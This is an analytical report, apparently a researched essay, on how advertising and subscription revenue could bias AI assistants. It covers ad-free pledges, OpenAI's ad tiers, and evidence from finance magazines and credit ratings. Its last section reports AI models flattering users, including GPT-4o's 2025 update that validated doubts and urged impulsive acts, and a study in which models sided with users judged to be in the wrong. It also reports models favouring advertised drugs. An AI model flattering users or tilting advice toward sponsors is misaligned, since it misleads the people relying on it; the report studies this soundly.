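| Did the contract include ad-free viewing? | Amazon could modify it | Yes | No |
| Main basis for the decision | Amazon's right to change benefits | Amazon's email and past practice | Silence in the terms |
| Outcome | Claims dismissed | Corrective email, once final | Claims dismissed |

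The Munich ruling was not final when the BayObLG decided its case, and an appeal against it would go to a different court. German law on the question may therefore remain unsettled until the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, rules.

Claude's users would start with a stronger case than Prime members did. Anthropic explicitly said this year that Claude is ad-free and will stay so, whereas the German plaintiffs had to rely on old marketing for something else. But if ads become common in AI assistants, the comparison with competitors would weaken the users' case unless the pledge outweighed it. In the United States, a clause allowing Anthropic to change Claude's features could defeat a claim, as Amazon's clause did.

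The BayObLG also refused to hear a collective claim for members who had paid the extra €2.99, because it couldn't assume that Amazon's message had misled all of them into paying. Some might have known that Amazon's right to make the change was doubtful and paid anyway. Claude's subscribers could face the same difficulty, because people choose an assistant for many reasons and each subscriber might have to prove that the pledge was one of them.

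### Ways to bind a company more tightly

A company that wanted users to rely on its pledge could make it enforceable, most simply by putting it in a contract. Anthropic could state in its terms of service that it won't show ads or accept payment to influence answers during any period a user has paid for, and that it can't change this term without the user's consent. Amazon has put an ad-free promise in its music terms, and the Bavarian court treated that wording as meaningful.

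A contractual ad-free pledge would expose Anthropic to litigation over borderline cases. If Claude books a hotel that pays Anthropic a commission, or summarises a web page that turns out to be sponsored, lawyers could argue that the company has broken the term for millions of users at once. Anthropic would have to define "advertiser", which it has avoided so far. The protection would also last only as long as the subscription, since Anthropic could decline to renew on the same terms.

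*Notice and refund rights* would be cheaper. The company might promise six months' warning of any ads, a refund for the unused part of a subscription, and a chance to delete old conversations before the change. In an invented example, five million people have annual plans at $200, with half a year left on average, and a quarter of them ask for their money back. The refunds would come to $125 million. That wouldn't stop a company expecting billions from ads, but it would compensate the people who feel most misled. The warning may help users more than the refund, because they could move to a competitor before the first ad appeared. The main drawback for the company is that rivals would learn its plans six months early.

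A *charter provision* would put the ban on ads in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, so managers couldn't introduce them on their own. In Delaware, the board normally has to propose a charter change and a majority of the shareholder vote has to approve it. The founders control that vote and the trust chooses most of the board, so in practice both would have to agree to lift the ban. Anthropic could also give the trust a veto over changes to this clause. That would suit the trust better than its present powers, because trustees could block ads without having to dismiss anyone.

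Shareholders and the trust could enforce such a provision, but users still couldn't. Charter language is also poorly suited to a product that changes every few months, since a ban drafted for chat windows might prohibit a harmless shopping feature or miss a harmful one. Ello, the social network with such a ban in its charter, eventually closed, though that doesn't show that the ban caused the closure.

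The most direct device is a penalty payable to a third party. Anthropic would sign a contract with, say, a consumer organisation, and owe it a large sum if ads or paid influence appeared in Claude. Individual users have little reason to sue because their losses are small, but a charity that stood to receive billions would have a strong reason to watch closely.

Adding a one-off penalty, F, to the earlier illustration shows the penalty's effect. As before, P is the yearly profit from trust, A the yearly profit from ads, r the discount rate and q the yearly chance of detection.

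- In an open reversal, the company compares P/r with A/r − F, so the pledge holds while A ≤ P + rF.
- In a secret breach, it pays F only when someone finds out, which is worth qF/(r + q) today. Honesty then pays while A ≤ Pq/r + qF.

With P at $2 billion, r at 10% and q at 5%, a $5 billion penalty raises the limit from $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year for an open reversal, but only from $1 billion to $1.25 billion for a secret breach. Even a very large penalty therefore deters hidden influence less than it deters visible ads, unless the chance of detection also rises.

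Anthropic could afford a penalty on this scale. According to Lichtenberg, it has put 846.8 million shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The legal design is harder, because American courts often refuse to enforce an agreed sum that punishes a breach without reflecting a reasonable estimate of the loss. The company might therefore have to place money or shares with an independent trustee in advance, which would tie up capital. The beneficiary could also threaten to sue over trivial cases, or accept half the sum to waive the rest, which would leave users with nothing. Requiring several unrelated beneficiaries to consent to any waiver would make such a deal harder.

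There is a reasonable case for not doing any of this. Nobody knows what assistants will cost to run in 2030, or how people will use them. If Anthropic ran short of money, a strict ban could force it to cut free access or raise prices when labelled ads would have harmed users less. Anthropic's argument from scientific uncertainty may also weaken as research advances. Binding rules prevent broken promises, as Kydland and Prescott argued, but a binding rule can still be a bad one, especially if it is written before anyone understands the problem.

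The argument for flexibility is much stronger for labelled ads than for secret payments. It is hard to think of circumstances in which users would benefit from an assistant that secretly took money to change its advice, or that used what they had confided during ad-free years to sell them things without asking. Anthropic could bind itself permanently on those two points and stay free to reconsider the rest. It would give up very little, since much of that conduct is probably already illegal, but users would be able to bring legal claims themselves instead of waiting for a regulator.

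## Ad-free paid tiers in assistants that also sell ads

Anthropic's ad-free pledge covers everyone who uses Claude, including people who pay nothing. OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's cheaper plans and sells more expensive plans without them. Subscribers to the ad-free plans would notice if ads appeared, but they can't tell whether OpenAI's advertising business has changed the answers they get.

### What OpenAI promised

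On 16 January 2026, before showing any ads, OpenAI published five principles for advertising in ChatGPT. Three say that ads serve its mission by making AI more accessible, that it keeps conversations private from advertisers, and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. The other two, "answer independence" and "choice and control", matter most to someone deciding whether to pay for an ad-free plan.

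Under its principle of answer independence, OpenAI states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. This applies to every plan, so a free user who sees a mattress ad and a subscriber who sees no ads should get equally neutral advice about sleep. If OpenAI keeps this promise, paying removes the ads and raises usage limits but doesn't make the advice more neutral.

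In its "choice and control" principle, OpenAI says it will "always offer a way to not see ads" and promises an ad-free paid tier, but it names no plan or price. In the same post, it says that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscriptions "will not include ads", but without the word "always". OpenAI could therefore put ads on Plus and still keep to the principle, as long as some more expensive plan had none.

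OpenAI has since reworded the promise. In an October copy of its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company promises to always offer "ad-free paid tiers", in the plural, and a free option without ads. This is more generous than the January wording, although OpenAI also says there that the ways to avoid ads may vary "by region and over time".

OpenAI also says there that it keeps ads and answers apart by running ads on "separate systems from our chat model", and that by default the model can't see the ad below its answer. This matters because a label doesn't stop a model from taking an ad into account. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. With a clearly labelled drug ad present, the models chose that drug in 47.6% of responses, compared with 35% without the ad.

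ChatGPT users can remove this barrier themselves by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shares the ad with the model. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence the reply, but the drug experiment suggests that the ad's content might. (OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, so in practice the problem is more likely to arise with a sofa than with a drug.)

### Who sees ads, and how to avoid them

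OpenAI had not moved any plan across the line between February, when it began testing ads, and the October copy of its help page.

| Plan | Ads | How to avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | Accept lower limits, or upgrade to Plus or Pro |
| Go | Yes | Upgrade to Plus or Pro, or return to Free and accept lower limits |
| Plus and Pro | No | Not needed |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu | No | Not needed |

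Users on the free plan can remove ads at no charge by choosing "Reduce message limits" in the ad settings. In return, they get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation and deep research. OpenAI gives no numbers on the help page, so users can't tell in advance how many messages they would lose.

A reporter who tried ChatGPT's free option to turn off ads for TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free* expected an ad under a reply to be only a small annoyance, and thought it would be much worse to hit the message limit in the middle of a conversation. When users without ads reach their limit, ChatGPT may show a banner inviting them to upgrade or turn the ads back on.

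Go subscribers pay but still see ads, and they can't use the free opt-out. They can use Temporary Chats, which are ad-free on every plan but don't draw on ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

The ads on Free and Go have changed more than the list of plans that carry them. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format, with ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating a picture. OpenAI said in February that it would show the most relevant eligible advertiser first, but it now weighs relevance together with how much each advertiser bids.

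None of this breaks the January principles. The day after launch, Battelle (2026) noted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that OpenAI had reserved the right to "evolve" its formats and buying models, and suggested that this left a large loophole.

### How ad revenue could affect people who pay

A Plus subscriber avoids the ads but still depends on a company that has ad income to protect. That income could affect the subscriber's answers in several ways, some with much stronger evidence than others.

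Advertising could most directly affect ad-free subscribers through the model. Training a separate model for every plan would be very expensive, and OpenAI's help page refers to "our chat model" in the singular. If OpenAI trained that model to describe advertisers' products slightly more favorably, Plus subscribers would read the same descriptions, with no ad nearby to make them suspicious. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says a company could train a model to earn ad revenue, but offers no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

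What outsiders have observed points mildly the other way. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the official documents of several AI companies and finds that they describe ads placed apart from the answer, with no disclosed selling of space inside the text. (Microsoft comes closest to mixing the two. Its Copilot assistant introduces each ad with an "ad voice" that explains how the ad relates to the conversation.)

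MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports the company SE Ranking's finding that ChatGPT's answer cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. If OpenAI were crudely biasing answers towards the company advertised below them, ChatGPT would probably cite advertisers more often. But a citation isn't a recommendation, and interpreting the figure would require knowing how often ChatGPT cites the same companies when they aren't advertising.

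Comparing answers on Free and Plus could only reveal influence confined to one plan, such as an instruction to favour sponsors that the model receives when it serves free users. Such instructions can work well, as with the sponsored flights in *Just Ask for a Table*, but a company can leave them out for subscribers. The comparison would miss a preference trained into a model that both plans share, and paying for Plus wouldn't protect subscribers from it.

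The model could also develop a preference for answers that suit ads without anyone intending it. AI companies train models partly on how users respond to answers. About 94% of ChatGPT users don't subscribe, so if everyone gave feedback at the same rate, about 94% of it would come from people on the free plan. The real share is probably lower, since subscribers presumably use ChatGPT more. If people rated an answer more highly when a convenient offer appeared beneath it, the model would learn to write answers that go well with offers, such as shortlists of things to buy, and would write them for subscribers too.

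Ads may affect the models through training, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI says that viewing, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory of the user, but that memory is separate from training. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether it trains models on conversations that carried ads or, if it does, whether it removes the ads' effect.

There is better evidence that advertising affects OpenAI's priorities. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that the company aims for $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, about 33 times its annualised pace in early December. Even if ChatGPT's audience doubled from the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in October, ads would have to earn about 17 times as much per user. That gives product teams a reason to favour features that lead people to buy things, and subscribers would often get the same features.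 OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but that wouldn't prevent this, because a short conversation can end in a sale.

In the one documented conflict between ads and product quality, OpenAI prioritized quality. Its "code red" of December 2025 delayed ads, along with agents for health and shopping, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The episode shows that ads and improvements to ChatGPT compete for the same resources, but not that ads have ever changed an answer.

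The clearest evidence concerns which plans carry ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted in January that OpenAI had left open the possibility of ads on more paid tiers. The company had already decided to put them on one, Go. That plan went on sale outside the United States in August 2025, about five months before OpenAI announced ads, so its early subscribers signed up for a paid plan without ads. OpenAI's rules make no exception for them.

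OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its more expensive plans, Plus, Pro and Enterprise, "will remain ad-free". This pledge is fairly firm, but like Anthropic's "will remain", it doesn't specify how long it lasts or set a penalty for breaking it. In the model by Ji and colleagues, ads eventually reach even the best plan if they earn enough. OpenAI's promise of at least one ad-free tier rules out that last step, but still allows ads in the other paid plans.

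Someone who moves from ChatGPT Plus to the free plan may also see ads based partly on what they said while they were subscribed. When personalised ads are on, OpenAI may use past chats and memories to select them, and it mentions no exception for chats from an ad-free period. Users can prevent this by turning personalisation off, and OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

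### Access for people who can't pay

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they fund access for people who cannot pay. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at Davos that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). In August, OpenAI wrote that the ad-supported free tier helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week.

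Most users seem willing to accept ads in exchange for free access. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports a poll of 409 people who use AI to answer questions, in which 83% said they would keep using free tiers that carried ads. Forrester expects about 6% to switch to a paid tier.

Free users can gain substantially from accepting ads. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw a hypothetical menu of ChatGPT plans, based on what ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity offer. The free plan without ads had an older model and limited capabilities. The free plan with ads had the latest model and full capabilities, and a subscription cost $20 a month. A student who can't afford the subscription might reasonably prefer the plan with ads.

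It is less clear how much access OpenAI's ads pay for. ChatGPT had a free plan for more than three years before its first ad, so ads didn't create free access. They may make it cheaper to sustain or allow higher limits, but OpenAI doesn't say in its August post how much additional free use ad revenue funds.

One objection to ad-free paid tiers is that they make neutrality something people have to buy. That would be true if OpenAI instructed the model to favour advertisers only when serving free users. If the bias were in the model that both tiers share, subscribers would be paying for neutrality and not getting it. If OpenAI keeps its answers independent of advertising, as it says it does, free users get neutral answers too, and subscribers are paying to avoid ads and to keep their conversations from being used to select ads.

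Ads may not be spread evenly among users who can't or won't pay. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* summarises a study by Lurie and colleagues, who created 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income and racial groups. The researchers collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations, about one for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, which supports OpenAI's promise about placement but doesn't show whether the answers were neutral.

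Accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds of receiving one fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income. If that rate held across the whole income range, an account associated with an income $50,000 higher than another's would have roughly 36% of the other account's odds.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) describes its analysis as covering the free and low-cost tiers, so this gap is in addition to the one between people who can afford Plus and people who can't. The researchers don't know what caused the gap within these tiers. Advertisers may have targeted some groups more than others, or the simulated users may have talked about different things.

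Anthropic limits use instead of selling ads. People on Claude's free plan see no ads, but once they reach a limit they have to wait or pay. OpenAI offers much the same arrangement in ChatGPT by letting free users opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages, though they can also keep the ads and get more messages. That extra choice makes OpenAI's free plan better on access, but Anthropic has no advertisers to please. OpenAI could make its trade-off much easier to judge by publishing the free plan's message limits with and without ads.

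## Evidence from news media and credit ratings on customer-funded advice

Ad-free pledges and ad-free paid tiers both assume that advice is more neutral when its users pay for it. Advertising in AI assistants is too new for anyone to have tested this properly, but economists have tested it in journalism and credit rating, and their results partly support it. Advertisers and other outside payers bias advice in their own favour, usually by a modest amount. But paying customers bias it too, and the best-known customer-funded rating agency has not been clearly more accurate than its rivals.

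### Advertisers and editors

Personal finance magazines recommend mutual funds and sell ads to the companies that run them. In 1996, several editors stated in one of these magazines, Kiplinger's Personal Finance, that advertisers had no influence over what they published. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) tested such claims by examining mentions of funds in three magazines and two national newspapers between 1997 and 2002.

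A fund from a heavy advertiser was more than twice as likely to appear on Money magazine's annual list of 100 recommended funds as a fund from a company that didn't advertise there (3.0% against 1.3%). This could be because better funds advertise more, so Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds of the same type in the same month and controlled for their fees, past returns, size and star ratings, as well as each company's total spending on ads. A company's ad spending in a publication over the previous year predicted favourable mentions of its funds in that publication at all three magazines, but at neither newspaper.

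To show the size of the effect, they predicted each magazine's picks with and without the influence of advertising. The last column gives the share of picks that differed between the two predictions.

| Publication | Share of its ad revenue from fund companies | Picks that advertising changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | 23% |
| SmartMoney | 16% | 22% |
| Money | 15% | 8.5% |
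| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | No effect found |
| New York Times | 1.1% | No effect found |

Influence appeared where a publication depended heavily on fund companies, but five publications are too few to show that dependence was the reason. The newspapers may have had more reputation to lose, and the Wall Street Journal column mostly reported news about funds instead of recommending them. The researchers also could not assign advertising at random, but they found that companies that began advertising in Money in the six months before the list came out were more likely to appear on it than companies that didn't. A long-standing match between a fund company and the magazine's readers would not easily explain this difference, and Reuter and Zitzewitz conclude that advertising probably caused it.

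Coverage can favor advertisers without an editor ordering it. A former reporter at one of the magazines told the researchers that staff would search a database for eligible funds, then choose among them partly by which had senior people available to quote. Large advertisers made a point of meeting reporters. An earlier study by Reuter found that Wine Spectator gave its advertisers slightly higher scores than other producers, relative to the scores of Wine Advocate, which takes no ads. Wine Spectator said that it tasted blind, but about half of the gap was associated with its choice of which wines to taste again. Like blind tasting, OpenAI's separation of its ad systems from its chat model blocks one route for advertiser influence. Whether that is enough depends on the other decisions people make about the assistant.

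The bias in fund recommendations cost readers very little. A favourable mention in one of the magazines was followed by an inflow of 7% to 8% of the fund's assets over the next year, so advertisers had something to gain, but the funds they displaced would have performed about as well. The recommendations had a larger fault, which was that they didn't beat the average fund. At Kiplinger's and SmartMoney, simply picking the funds with the lowest fees would have. Reuter and Zitzewitz suggest that this would have made for boring journalism, since the cheapest funds hardly change from month to month. If so, the wish to give readers something new may have cost them more than the advertisers did. (The researchers also note that a focus on low fees might have made readers less responsive to ads for expensive funds, so advertisers can't be ruled out here either.)

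Consumer Reports takes no ads, but the US stock funds it recommended returned 0.13 percentage points a month less than the average fund of their type. The difference was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for risk.

Advertisers' influence matters more when advertisers and readers want opposite things. Beattie and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, studied how US newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Reader demand can't explain this, because readers want more information about a dangerous car and the manufacturer wants less. It could still explain coverage of mutual funds, since readers may like to hear about companies whose ads they have seen.

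A missing article is also very hard for a reader to notice, and so is a recall that an assistant leaves out when comparing three cars.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings offer the closest thing to an experiment on who pays. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Investors used to pay for these grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, then, the two agencies graded the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

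Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. A general change in the bond market can't explain this, because it would have moved Moody's ratings too.

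Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average. This lowered the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

This is probably the best evidence for customer funding, since the same company sold the same product before and after the change. Jiang and colleagues show that S&P became more generous where that was profitable, but this doesn't quite show that its earlier ratings were more accurate.

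The conflict has persisted through several rounds of reform. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade companies whose loans become more expensive after a downgrade, especially if those companies were among the agencies' most profitable clients. This continued after the major agencies reached legal settlements with the US government.

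A customer-funded competitor may help even people who don't buy from it. Egan-Jones, a credit rating agency founded in 1995, sold its ratings to investors by subscription. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began covering them. The sample has about 12,000 observations of 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, according to a CFA Institute digest (2014) of the paper. Once Egan-Jones covered a company, S&P's rating of it became three times as responsive to changes in the risk of default.

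S&P seems to have reacted only when the Egan-Jones rating was lower than its own. If S&P had just been copying a useful source, it should have reacted to higher ratings too. Xia attributes the difference to S&P's concern for its reputation, which suffers more when an agency misses bad news than when it misses good news. Competition alone doesn't produce this result. Earlier research had found that when Fitch, a third agency paid by issuers, gained market share, the ratings from S&P and Moody's became friendlier to issuers and less informative. Some doubt remains because Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, and it may have chosen them just as their risks were becoming easier to see. Xia ran three further tests to address this, and their results agree with the main finding.

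### What subscribers want from a rating agency

*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three agencies paid by issuers and found no general advantage for either way of paying. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and had similar or lower accuracy. This suggests that customer payment is not enough to make advice neutral. On its *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* web page, Egan-Jones promotes other research, including a study that found S&P's ratings inflated compared with those of Egan-Jones. The two findings may come from different periods, and a company's selection of studies about itself deserves some suspicion.

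*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) explains why subscribers might want inaccurate ratings. Insurance companies buy many of the bonds being rated, and regulators make them hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings. They must hold $0.40 for every $100 of bonds in the safest category and $4.60 in the third. Riskier bonds also pay more interest, so an insurer would like a risky bond's interest rate on a bond that is rated safe.

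Fazeli tested this on 768 ratings that Egan-Jones gave to newly issued bonds from 89 companies between 2013 and 2015. Within each rating category, he sorted bonds by how much more interest they paid than US government debt. After allowing for the companies' finances, he estimated that the odds of a better Egan-Jones rating were about 2.8 times as high for the quarter that paid the most as for the quarter that paid the least. Moody's ratings showed no such pattern. The 2.8 figure is rough, since the paper is a draft and covers only 89 companies.

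A later study supports the direction of the earlier result. In *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings*, Bonsall and colleagues (2024) found that Egan-Jones gave overly favourable ratings to companies in which more of its clients had invested. It was also slower to downgrade those companies and rated them less accurately. They conclude that subscriber payment is unlikely to resolve conflicts of interest and instead changes the kind of conflict.

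Clients don't always want a high rating, because some investors hold short positions, which gain value when a company does badly. Tang, Peytcheva and Li (2020), in *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, asked graduate business students to act as analysts at an agency that investors pay. All the students saw the output of a rating model, but some were told that an important client would gain if the company did well, and others that the client would gain if it did badly. The students shifted their ratings in the client's favour. The shift was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated and likely to examine the rating. The students had no careers at stake, so the experiment shows that the temptation exists but gives little indication of how strong it is at a real agency.

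Egan-Jones's record shows how the temptation could arise. In 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned the agency for falsely stating that it didn't know its clients' positions. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), an article by Tang and colleagues for a Columbia Law School blog, reports that Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst, received information about those positions in at least three cases.

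The SEC also bans an agency from issuing a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous year. In 2022 Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty to settle charges that included breaking this rule, without admitting or denying the findings, according to *Recent SEC Case Highlights Concern for Conflicts in Obtaining Ratings*, from the fund managers' association AIMA. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the rule after an insurance company ordered an unusually large number of ratings. These cases establish that large customers had the means to influence Egan-Jones, but not that any particular rating was wrong.

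### Newspapers and their readers

Newspaper readers have this kind of leverage only as a group. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) measured the political slant of US daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. One phrase that indicated slant was "personal accounts", a partisan term for privatising part of the state pension, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is "media bias" just good business?* (2006), which describes an early version of the study. The researchers then estimated which slant would earn each newspaper the most money, given the politics of its local readers, and compared that with its actual slant.

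Readers clearly preferred news that agreed with them, and newspapers slanted their coverage to match. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant between papers. Ownership, which people often blame for slant, explained far less.

Gentzkow and Shapiro didn't compare newspapers with and without advertising. Newspapers that sell ads also need readers, so they have a reason to please them whether readers or advertisers provide most of their revenue. Dropping ads therefore keeps the existing motive to please the audience and removes one interest that competes with it. Although 20% is a substantial share of the variation, other causes account for most of it.

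Slanting news to suit readers is less clearly wrong than hiding a recall to protect a carmaker, since readers like the slant. But people don't always like what benefits them. Readers of the finance magazines, for example, apparently preferred exciting funds to cheap ones.

Reuter and Zitzewitz point out that political slant is partly self-correcting, because left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers compete for attention and a careful reader can buy both. But no publication has a commercial reason to be biased against advertisers, so nothing offsets a bias towards them, and this difference favours customer funding.

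### Which findings apply to assistants

The findings on advertisers apply fairly directly to AI assistants. Fund companies gained most where many options were about equally good, so that favouring one did little visible harm. The same is true of running shoes, hotels and magnesium supplements. If the link between bias and dependence on advertisers is real, it is mildly reassuring about ChatGPT. OpenAI's many advertisers together supply only a small part of its income, so it has little reason to please any one of them. That would change if OpenAI neared its ad revenue target, or if a few industries bought most of the ads.

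Commercial ties can also cause bias when the payment is for a different service. Moody's and S&P bought two agencies that score companies on their environmental and social conduct. *Do commercial ties influence ESG ratings?* (2024) reports that those agencies then raised their scores by about 17% of a standard deviation for companies that were already paying Moody's or S&P for credit ratings. The shift is small, but an ad-free pledge doesn't address this kind of tie, and Claude's users may well ask about companies that buy Anthropic's services.

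The specific conflict at Egan-Jones, whose subscribers wanted generous ratings because a regulator relied on them, applies much less to AI assistants. Someone who asks an assistant which mattress to buy gains nothing from an overly favorable answer, because they will sleep on the mattress themselves. The exception is a user who needs the answer to convince somebody else, such as a manager who wants to forward an assessment of a plan to the board. An ordinary subscriber also cannot put pressure on the company by threatening to leave. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, a customer would have to spend about $6.7 billion a year to reach the 10% of revenue that worries the SEC, and only a very large business partner could come near that.

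The newspaper finding probably applies even more strongly to assistants. A newspaper prints one edition for a whole city, so it can match only the average reader. An assistant can adjust to each person, and the obvious risk is flattery, where a model agrees with whatever the user already believes. The correction that Reuter and Zitzewitz describe would also be weaker, because two assistants could each agree with the same user, while two newspapers with opposite politics will disagree whoever is reading.

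Xia's result is the most encouraging one for customer funding, but it is also the hardest to apply to AI assistants. Egan-Jones could embarrass S&P because both had rated the same company and investors could see both ratings. Assistants answer each user in private, and two people who ask about insomnia should often get different answers. If ChatGPT described an advertiser's product too warmly to one of them, neither Anthropic nor any other user would know. An ad-free rival can therefore put pressure on OpenAI over visible ads, but much less over how ChatGPT words its answers.

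Credit rating has begun to face the same problem. Much of Egan-Jones's work is now private ratings, which typically go only to the client who ordered them. Bloomberg's *A New Ratings Game* (2025) reported that the firm graded more than 3,000 private credit investments in 2024 with about 20 analysts. When the SEC refused the exemption, it said that such secrecy could increase the risk of undue influence, because outsiders struggle to identify questionable ratings. Everyone in the experiment by Tang and colleagues knew who the client was, and it was the prospect of expert scrutiny that reduced the bias.

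Privacy does give assistants one commercial advantage over rating agencies. Investors can pass a rating on to others who haven't paid for it, and Bongaerts (2019) argues in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* that this is one reason investor-funded agencies don't take over the market, even though their ratings are more accurate in his model. Two investor-funded agencies, LACE and Realpoint, changed owners in 2010 and then moved towards charging issuers. An assistant's answer about one person's sleep is of little use to anybody else, so people who want such advice can't easily get it through someone else's subscription. Subscriptions may therefore fund assistants for longer than they funded rating agencies, at least among the minority of users who are willing to pay.

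## How subscription and usage revenue can bias answers

An AI company that takes no money from advertisers still earns more when subscribers renew, when they move to a more expensive plan and, under usage-based pricing, when the model processes more text. A single subscriber has little influence, but the company can learn what millions of subscribers like and train its model accordingly. There is good evidence that this training can produce flattery. There is almost no evidence on whether the incentive to sell upgrades biases answers, and the research on billing mostly examines what a dishonest company could do without being caught.

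### How user ratings reward flattery

People renew a subscription to an assistant they like, so the company has a reason to find out what they like. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used those ratings in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. When the signals conflict, their relative weights determine which answer scores highest.

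Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles (the numbers below are invented). A candid reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and helpfulness and 0.5 for users' approval. A reply that praises the user's courage scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so a company can end up with an assistant that flatters users even if nobody there wanted that.

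OpenAI believes something similar happened in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the field's term for this kind of flattery. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

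OpenAI's pre-launch checks also relied on users' approval. The company gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the old version the next day.

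ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so advertisers can't have caused this. OpenAI's account is good evidence that users' approval can push a model towards flattery, although the company called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the clicks. The account doesn't show that OpenAI was chasing subscriptions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A company that preferred not to discuss revenue would also describe the mistake this way, so the explanation doesn't rule out a revenue motive.

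The quick withdrawal suggests that obvious flattery is bad for business, but a milder version might have stayed in use. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over it even when users seemed happy with the model.

### Whether people come back to a flatterer

The best evidence on users' preferences comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of the requests, where members of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

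Every model endorsed users more often than people did, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). They included Claude, which has never carried ads, and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a subscription. Flattery therefore doesn't depend on any one way of charging. A likelier common cause is training on what people prefer, which companies do whether advertisers or subscribers pay them, much as newspapers slant towards their readers under either arrangement. (The tests took place in 2025, on models that the companies have since replaced, so the percentages may not describe current assistants.)

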